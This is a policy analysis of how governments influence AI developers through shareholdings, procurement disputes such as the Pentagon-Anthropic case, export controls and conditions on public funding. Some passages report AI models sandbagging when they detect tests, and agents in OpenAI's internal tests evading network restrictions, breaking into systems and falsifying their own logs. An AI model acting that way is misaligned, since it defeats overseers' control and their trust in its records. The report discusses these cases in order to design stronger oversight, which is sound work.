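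*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Trump had told TIME he "might" take stakes in both companies. He ruled out nationalising the frontier laboratories in the same interview, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. By early December neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Nobody has said publicly whether the shares would carry votes. Altman has presented the plan as a way to share AI's profits with the public, and a passive stake would be enough for that.

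Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity, in shares. A company would owe the tax once its annual AI sales reached $200 million, according to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so Google and Meta would both have to split.

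Under Bernie Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the public's half of the votes (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). The public would get as many board seats as the other owners and could block decisions it considered harmful, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders told AP that the public needed a "significant seat at the table".

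With exactly half the votes and board seats, the public's representatives would have real power, but mostly to block decisions. They could stop a dangerous release if it came to a vote, but they couldn't order a discount for hospitals or a larger safety budget unless somebody on the other side agreed. The other owners could also block proposals, and a deadlocked board might leave managers to carry on as before.

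The fund's dividends are less certain than its voting power. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and expects a 5% annual dividend to pay every American $1,000, according to Fortune (2026). That dividend would total $350 billion, which is enough to pay each American about $1,000. But OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, so it has no profits to distribute. A commission that had promised annual cheques would also be under pressure to approve profitable releases.

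The Trump administration hasn't backed the bill. Vice-President Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to cash payments. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control.

Neither plan involves the government paying for AI. OpenAI would give its shares away, while Sanders would take them by law. Sanders's plan would give the state more say because Congress would write the voting rights and the companies couldn't refuse.

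### Other states as shareholders

European governments have owned parts of Airbus's parent company for decades. Their influence was clearest in 2012, when the parent, then called EADS, tried to merge with the British defence company BAE Systems. France was a major shareholder in EADS, while Germany held no shares directly and relied on the carmaker Daimler to represent its interests. Britain had a golden share in BAE that limited foreign ownership. The governments disagreed about state shareholdings and national influence, and the companies gave up in October after a month of public negotiations. Many saw German opposition as the main obstacle, but BAE's largest private shareholder also disliked the deal.

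The governments could stop a merger between companies that needed their orders and permission. They had less influence over everyday business, and EADS soon reduced it further. Since 2013 France, Germany and Spain have together held about a quarter of the company, with no right to appoint its directors. Separate agreements protect sensitive French and German defence work, and give the two governments a more reliable say over the activities they care most about than general voting power would.

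Much smaller holdings have given Chinese state bodies a formal role in technology companies. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. The stake gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and, reportedly, a say over content and business strategy. State bodies have taken similar stakes, whose Chinese name translates as "special management shares", in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba.

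These shares give officials information and a chance to object before a company acts. It is hard to tell how much they add to the state's power, because the same officials can fine the company, suspend its apps or refuse its licences. China has also required public chatbots to pass security assessments since 2023, whoever owns them. ByteDance says the state's stake covers only some of its services in China, and it is unclear whether the director has any say over its AI models.

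Gulf governments own shares in three leading American developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so Humain now owns SpaceX shares. These funds haven't disclosed any right to influence the models. They have a good reason to avoid one, because a foreign state that gets a board seat or secret technical information at such a company can face an American security review.

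State investors could still gain influence over a company that hopes for more of their money. In a message to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give Gulf states some soft power over the company. He proposed taking their money without accepting other demands. The prospect of further investment is *F* in the leverage formula, and it will matter less to Anthropic now that the company is listed on the stock market.

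| Holding | How the state gets it | Board seats | Votes or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| US in Intel | Releases grants it had already awarded | None | Must usually vote with the board |
| US in US Steel | Approves a foreign takeover | One | Veto over named decisions |
| US in OpenAI (proposed) | Gift | Undecided | Undecided |
| US in large AI developers (Sanders's bill) | Tax paid in shares | Half | Half the votes |
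| France, Germany and Spain in Airbus | Long-standing holdings and later purchases | No right to appoint | About a quarter of the votes together |
| China in ByteDance's subsidiary | Buys 1% | One of three | Reported say over content |
| Gulf states in US developers | Invest alongside private funds | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Does a part-owner regulate less strictly?

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same worry about OpenAI's offer as Kalash does, that a part-owner will treat its company leniently. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Intel's board heard something similar when the Commerce Department's lawyer mentioned what the administration could do to help the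 company, "including with customers".

A 5% stake adds little to the US government's existing financial conflict of interest, because the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a rule costs a profitable developer $100, the government loses $21 in tax. A 5% stake adds a loss of $3.95, its share of the remaining $79. A 50% stake would add $39.50, making the total loss nearly three times the loss from tax alone.

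However, a tax applies to every company, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favour it over Anthropic. Equal stakes in all the leading developers, as Altman suggested, would reduce that problem, but would also give the government a reason to protect the whole group against new competitors and free open-weight models. Politicians also notice a share price more than tax receipts; Trump, for example, regularly boasts about the gains on the government's Intel shares.

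Evidence from older industries suggests that owning a company can conflict with regulating it. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. For example, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the Clean Air Act. But governments owned these facilities outright, and many belonged to cities that would have had to pay any fine from public funds. A small stake in a rich company might have much less effect.

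European telephone companies are a closer comparison, because governments often owned only part of them. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the fees that new competitors paid to connect calls to the old national networks in 15 EU countries between 1997 and 2003. Higher fees favoured the old company, and fees were higher where the state owned more of it. The effect of state ownership was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

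The case of General Motors shows how hard it is to prove favouritism in a single case. The US Treasury owned about 61% of the carmaker after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The safety regulator had twice considered investigating the airbag failures and decided against it, first in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and again in 2010, when the government was the main owner.

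Suspending the state's votes, as Kalash suggests, would stop ministers from using them to interfere in the company. But the state would still gain when the share price rises, so it would still have a reason to regulate the company gently.

The separate fund he proposes would do more to keep the two roles apart, particularly if ministers couldn't direct it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund can't hold more than 10% of a listed company's votes, and it invests only abroad, so Norway regulates few of the companies in the fund. An American fund with shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would be invested in companies that American agencies regulate. Sanders's commission would have some independence, but he wants it to use its votes, and the president would nominate its members as well as appointing the heads of many of those agencies.

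The United States currently separates ownership from regulation even less. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, administers export controls on AI chips and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. If it also held shares in OpenAI, the same secretary would be responsible for the value of the stake and for tests that might delay OpenAI's next release. The experience of the telephone companies suggests that a government that wants both the shares and strict rules should give the regulator its own legal powers, secure funding and a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

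## How much control comes from buying and regulating rather than funding?

A government can have power over an AI developer it has never financed, because it can refuse to buy the developer's models and restrict who receives them abroad. In 2026 the US government did both to Anthropic, which it had paid only as a customer. The episode gives some idea of how much control a state has without offering grants or buying shares.

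### What Anthropic's contract allowed

US intelligence and defence agencies started using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company for up to $200 million. Department staff used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, under a looser usage policy than the public one. The policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

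The court calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it couldn't see the department's requests, alter the model or switch it off, so it had to trust officials to keep to the terms. The contract therefore bound the state as well as Anthropic, but only while the state remained a customer. American agencies can normally end a contract whenever they choose, provided they pay for work already done.

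In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons that act without human control.

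The department maintained that commanders, not suppliers, decide how to use lawful weapons and information. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. One of his deputies, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had expected the department to phone for permission if it needed an exception. That would be a serious drawback in a war, though the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

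### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

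Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the boycott threatened much more. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It still didn't give in, and the terms didn't change.

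The government's interest in the technology made its threats less convincing. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

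Lin heard the California case on the first statute. She suspended the designation on 26 March, as Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reported, and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute also didn't allow Hegseth to make contractors end all their business with the company. But she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

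The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges said the statute didn't require a bad motive, because it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions.

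The two rulings rely on different kinds of restriction. The usage policy binds the customer without changing the software, while training changes what the model will do, whatever the contract allows. A military buyer has good reason to worry about restrictions built in through training, since it might discover a refusal in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in support of the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. However, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they use it, and the record in California contained no explanation of why those tests wouldn't reveal a problem.

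The majority's reading also seems very broad. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could apply it to any software company that can push out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion or deception.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors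 from using it in defence work. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers.

### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. The agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the published clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. After criticism, the two sides added a promise not to use the models intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans.

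Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. OpenAI's models would run on cloud servers with its own safety software, so it could do more than Anthropic could to detect or block a prohibited use. Anthropic's written limits on weapons were stricter, because a change in the department's policy would not have loosened them, but Anthropic had no way to check that officials were following them.

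Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems a few days earlier, and Google reportedly accepted similar wording in April. The Pentagon thus got terms from several other developers that Anthropic had refused. Competition between suppliers made the Pentagon's threat to leave Anthropic believable, just as competition between five teams made the South Korean ministry's threat believable.

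### SpaceX, a supplier the government couldn't drop

The government had few alternatives to SpaceX. From 2006, NASA paid the company about $396 million, in instalments tied to technical milestones, to help develop the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon capsule. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion. SpaceX kept ownership of the designs and could sell launches to other customers at prices it chose.

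This was a good bargain for NASA, which got the transport it needed for cargo and later astronauts for much less than it would probably have paid under a traditional contract. But the deal didn't give the government lasting leverage over SpaceX, and by 2025 each depended on the other.

In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start to decommission Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that July that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and that officials had concluded most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cancel.

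SpaceX's government contracts were worth far more than Anthropic's $200 million, so cancelling them would have hurt SpaceX much more. The threat to cancel them was still weaker, because the government would also have hurt itself. A state that wants to keep its leverage as a customer therefore needs to support a second supplier before the first becomes indispensable. NASA tried this by also paying Boeing to develop a crew capsule, but Boeing's Starliner ran into serious technical problems.

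The same difficulty could now affect AI. SpaceX owns xAI, so a government that wants to punish the company over an AI model's behaviour has to consider the effect on rocket launches.

### Was the delay of GPT-5.6 voluntary?

The US government has also influenced when developers release models to the public. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to qualify. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and would work with the government to choose those partners.

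The order describes this framework as voluntary and says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the order left the Commerce Department free to use export controls.

The department did so ten days later. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. DW reported that the government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said its own tests had found only a few known bugs, but it complied by disabling both models for every customer.

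This order was compulsory, and the talks that followed gave the government a say over safety. The administration relaxed the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable had been unavailable for 19 days.

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices asked the company to limit the first release, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". About 20 partners got the model on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

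The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the partners did. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but didn't give details. Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether the review made the model much safer. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

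The official was right about the order, since OpenAI could legally have refused. The review of GPT-5.6 also took place before the agencies' 1 August deadline for designing the framework. But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so ignoring a request from the same administration would have been risky.

Fear of export controls probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason for working with officials on the release. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had started doing so before Anthropic shut down Fable. OpenAI may also have wanted help with testing, or a good relationship with a large customer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up a lot of permanent machinery for reviewing models.

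The government got 13 days of limited release from OpenAI by asking, and a complete shutdown from Anthropic by using export law. It did not rely on having funded the developer in either case.

### A share of chip sales to China

Export licences can also bring in money. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips in China if they paid the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

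The legal basis for the payment was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for processing or considering a licence application. The administration could argue that the companies had offered the money voluntarily. That argument is not very convincing when the government controls the licence, but Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue over a deal that reopened a large market. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government still hadn't published a regulation to put the payment into effect.

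The administration later decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% share, and in January 2026 it gave this arrangement a firmer legal basis. It required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and charged a 25% tariff when they arrived. The government therefore taxes an import instead of an export, under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

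The original deal would have brought the government $150 million for every $1 billion of H20 sales. Such a deal gives the government a financial reason to approve chips it might otherwise block, much as launch aid gave European governments a reason to want more aircraft sold. But the government can't make anyone buy the chips. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, and Nvidia sold very few after the deal.

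### Who can stop ASML selling to China?

The Dutch company ASML is a good case for comparing the control governments get from funding with the control they get from regulation, because it benefited from publicly funded American research and later faced limits on its sales. It is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, including those used for AI.

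Three US Energy Department laboratories did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In March 1997 they agreed to develop the technology commercially with a group of American chipmakers led by Intel, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998). The companies paid for this stage, but the laboratories had the knowledge the companies needed. ASML joined the programme in June 1999 (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999).

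The Energy Department could have kept ASML out, so it had the leverage to demand terms. ASML promised to set up a research centre in the United States and to buy from American suppliers 55% of the components for the machines it sold there, according to the encyclopaedia article *ASML Holding*. None of the reported terms limited which other countries it could sell to. The department used its leverage to secure work for American companies, as the Airbus governments did for their own factories.

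When ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American competitor, in 2001, it also had to promise a "good faith effort" to sell a subsidiary with valuable lens-polishing technology within six months, according to a trade press report quoted in *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*. The US government obtained this promise through its national security review of the takeover, not through its research funding.

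ASML needs a Dutch licence to export EUV machines because they are on an international list of sensitive goods that European law applies. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government let a licence for one sale to China lapse, and it has allowed no EUV sales there since. This record doesn't support some commentators' claim that the research agreement of the 1990s gives Washington its power to restrict ASML's sales to China today.

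US officials had looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American export rules covered the foreign-made machine only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in January 2020 that a Commerce Department audit had found that they did not. If the research agreement had given the US government a veto, officials would not have needed to conduct the audit or press the Dutch government.

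The 55% sourcing promise was meant to create jobs and applied only to machines sold in the United States. If a similar rule had covered every machine, the Chinese sale might have fallen under American law, depending on which parts counted. The US government could then have blocked foreign sales 20 years after the promise was made.

Dutch and American laws both limit exports of ASML's older machines. The Netherlands began to require licences for the company's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September 2023. A month later the United States removed its 25% threshold for American content in some less advanced models bound for advanced Chinese chip factories, so any controlled American part brought them under US export rules. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024. The United States had power over the machines because they contained American parts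 and because it had influence over an ally, and it could change its rules without asking ASML.

### Speed, legal limits and foreign buyers

| Source of power | Speed | Main legal limit | Reach over foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Months of negotiation | The supplier has to agree | None, unless the contract restricts other sales |
| Exclusion from defence work | Immediate, with 180 days to remove Claude | Procurement statutes and constitutional rights | None directly |
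| Voluntary review | About two weeks for GPT-5.6 | The developer can refuse | Temporary, if the developer delays its release |
| Export control | Three days after Fable's release | Export statutes, and a constitutional ban on export taxes | Direct, for products the law covers |
| Funding condition | At signing, or when the next instalment is due | The contract has to cover the decision | Only if the contract restricts sales and the developer can still control copies |

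The executive can usually act much faster than the courts. Lin suspended Anthropic's first designation after about four weeks but took six months to reach a final ruling, and the other case is still open. Anthropic was able to wait, but a smaller developer that depended on defence contractors might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before any judge looked at them.

Export control has the greatest reach over foreign buyers, but it can cut off people it isn't aimed at. To exclude foreigners from Fable, Anthropic excluded Americans as well. Export control also works badly once customers have the weights. A purchase contract covers much less, but both sides can fit it to a particular use, and it doesn't interrupt anyone else's access.

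Law and money also tend to achieve different things. The US government used its legal powers to stop sales, delay access and exclude a supplier, and in Fable's case this led to extra safeguards. It used money to get things it wanted built, such as the Dragon capsule. A state that wants a model in its own language or a version for an isolated military network will probably have to pay for it.

Most governments don't have the American combination of powers. India and Germany can regulate what Anthropic sells within their borders, but they can't use their own export laws to withdraw an American model from customers in a third country. To influence those sales, they have to bargain with the company or with Washington.

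## Can public money be made conditional on safety?

A government without American export powers can still refuse to pay for a dangerous model. Existing public AI programmes have few safety requirements, at least in their published terms. Researchers and campaigners have made more detailed proposals, but they disagree on whether the state should pay private developers, partner with them or build a model itself.

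### Four proposals

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries too small to build frontier models alone run a developer together. The founding governments would decide whether to license its models, host them centrally or release them openly. Appointed managers would make most other decisions, because slow consensus has held back earlier multinational projects. The plan commits the developer to responsible AI, partly to attract researchers, but it contains no test that could stop a release. It also doesn't cover what would happen if the managers refused to delay a model, though the governments could presumably replace them.

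*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The US government would have the final say, presumably on release too, but allies and companies could object or leave. The partners would start with a pilot model and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger computing cluster. If the partnership went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to it first, and eventually perhaps only to it. A company that refused to join could still build smaller models, but it would struggle to stay at the frontier.

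*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of frontier development, without arguing that it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to stop the project at four checkpoints: before the main training, after it, before staff start to use the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, a supermajority of the board would have to vote to continue. Public release is not a checkpoint, though a model the board won't let staff use would probably not reach the public either. The government might be able to compel unwilling companies to take part under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether this would work in practice.

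The fourth proposal, *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes most subsidies for AI companies. It would have Congress attach conditions to all federal support for data centres. The conditions cover energy, jobs, local approval and executive pay but not model testing, so the government would have no say over the release of models. But the penalties are much more specific than those in the other plans. A company that broke a condition would automatically have to repay money in proportion to the breach. After repeated breaches, it would lose its support, have to repay with interest and become ineligible for more.

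In the first three plans, governments control the project or help run it, so a refusal would mostly be an internal dispute. India, South Korea and Canada fund companies they don't run. A government in their position would probably do best to combine Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints with the AI Now Institute's penalties.

None of the AI programmes compared earlier has published a clause that makes an instalment depend on a safety test or lets the funder veto a release or take over a model. Some unpublished contracts may contain one. There is therefore no public record of how frontier developers respond to such clauses, and the best guide is how similar ones have worked in other industries.

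### Testing before each instalment

The simplest safety clause makes each instalment of funding depend on a test by an outside evaluator. An inspector can verify who ran the test, its result and which version of the model was tested. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters them, shows whether the developer later releases the same version.

It is much harder to verify that a model that passes its tests is safe. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hastings-Woodhouse also points out that many tests measure abilities far below the level that could cause a catastrophe. She would therefore require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. American nuclear regulators similarly expect a reactor's designers to show that a large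 meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a state that insisted on one would often have to pause the project.

A developer could train its model to do well on the agreed test without making it safer in general, or hire an evaluator who wants repeat business. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest that laboratories pay evaluators through a common fund run by an independent body. They also want that body to define each review before it starts, so that nobody can change the pass mark afterwards. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit from more review, but both suggestions are sensible.

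If the state pays in four instalments and tests the model before each one, the last test takes place with a quarter of the training still to come, so no payment depends on a test of the finished model. The state should, as the Pentagon did with the F-35's software, withhold some of the money until a final test. However, the Pentagon had a specification to test that software against, and there is no equally precise specification for a general-purpose AI model.

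### Who holds the weights, and who can release them

A state that keeps a copy of the model's weights has a backup in case the developer fails, but the developer can still release its own copy. To control release by holding the weights, the state must have the only complete copy. An inspector can check that the state's copy works and matches the version the evaluators tested, but nobody can prove that the developer has no other copy.

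Custody therefore has to start when training does, on machines the state controls, because a developer that trains elsewhere has months to copy the model. Even then, the developer could use the model's outputs to train another model, or build the successor somewhere else. The Indian navy's call for a model whose weights it would own exclusively comes fairly close to this clause, but that model would have only one customer.

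Belfield describes a technical alternative, in which chips would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic key. A state could then block the next run without holding any weights. In 2024 he expected this feature to need several more years of development, so a funder shouldn't rely on it yet.

A contractual veto doesn't depend on custody, but it needs a careful definition of release. Otherwise a developer could avoid the veto by calling the release a preview, offering the model to a thousand business customers or describing a new model as an update. It could also keep the model to itself and use it to speed up its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to approve internal use because a model can do harm before the public sees it, for example if someone steals the weights. An inspector can easily check whether the public can use a model,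 but needs the developer's records to see how its staff use it.

Before release, the state can ask a court to enforce the veto. After release, it can still act against a hosted model if the clause also covers withdrawal. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract should also specify what evidence justifies a stop, how long it lasts and how the developer can appeal. They found in October 2026 that no frontier laboratory had said who outside the company could order a stop.

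A government that has paid for most of a model would find it harder to use a veto than the US government did at US Steel, where it had no money at stake.

### Security standards and incident reports

Security is probably the easiest safety condition to inspect. An inspector can check who has access to the model weights, examine the buildings and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. Level three should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels four and five are meant to stop attacks by states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level three.

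At the highest security levels, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and disclose their finances and drug use. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder, so a developer has good reason to avoid them. It could protect its main site well but keep a less secure copy elsewhere. It could also give a customer early access, which is how one of Mistral's models leaked. The state can't undo a theft, so it would need to demand better protection beforehand.

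A government requirement can also help a developer that wants better security. American employers generally can't exclude non-citizens from a job unless the government requires it, so a company may be unable to adopt some of the strictest security rules on its own.

Incident reporting looks easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare the time of a report with the developer's logs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the 1959 channel cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

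A fast reporting channel works only if someone recognises the problem. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. A clause that required a report within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident might have produced no report for two months. A better clause would require a report of specific signs, such as any unapproved connection to the internet, before anyone decides how serious they are.

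The logs may also be wrong. Agents in the OpenAI tests falsified records of their own activity, so an inspector needs logs from a separate system that the agents can't alter. A developer might also classify a serious incident as a minor one. Protecting whistleblowers would help, because employees are often the only people who know. A duty to report can still be useful after the final payment, but the state then needs another way to enforce it.

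### Taking over the model or taking back the money

Some public contracts let the state run a service when the contractor can't. The British government took over trains on the East Coast main line in 2009 and again in 2018, after private operators got into financial trouble. A similar clause for AI could keep a model running for hospitals if its developer went bankrupt. It could also apply if the developer refused to correct a serious fault.

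To take over a hosted model, the state would need the weights, the software that runs them, suitable machines and people who understand the system. An inspector can test this by having a separate team start the model from the state's copy. Without such a rehearsal, a developer could formally meet the clause but leave out software that the model needs. The train crews stayed when the railway changed hands, but AI researchers could easily leave for other jobs. The state would also have to repair the model's fault or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, taking over the developer's service does not affect other people's copies.

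A government can claw back funding after the last payment, as long as the developer still has money. The AI Now Institute wants agencies to check compliance with independent evidence, such as wage records for a promise about jobs, rather than accept a company's own statement. It would enforce conditions against the parent company so that companies can't use subsidiaries to avoid them. It also says that many conditions in the CHIPS Act were not legally binding, and that officials weakened them when they implemented the act.

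Applying these rules to safety is harder. A government can use wage records to count missing jobs, but nobody knows how much of a $900 million subsidy it should reclaim for a skipped test, so the contract would have to set the amounts in advance. Automatic clawback could also discourage a developer from reporting an incident if the report triggered repayment. The contract should penalize concealment and give a developer that promptly reports a problem time to fix it.

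### A developer fails the third test

Suppose the state in the earlier example delivers its $1.2 billion of compute in four equal tranches. After the third, outside evaluators find that the model can help an amateur break into a power company's network. Under the contract, the developer must correct this before it gets the fourth tranche. Further training and testing would cost the developer $0.4 billion, mostly in delayed sales.

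In that example, withholding the last tranche would cost the developer only $0.2 billion, so it would do better to refuse to make the repair. A believable clawback clause would raise the cost of refusing to $0.5 billion, so the developer would make the repair. If a competitor were about to launch a similar model and the delay would cost $0.8 billion, even clawback and the hope of another grant might not be enough to persuade it.

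If the developer refuses, it can rent other machines to finish training, or release the model as it is. A state with sole custody of the weights can prevent both by withholding them. A state with only a veto has to go to court quickly, and one with neither can withhold the fourth tranche and criticise the release.

If the developer has already released the model, the state's options depend mainly on how it did so.

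| State's action | Hosted model | Open weights |
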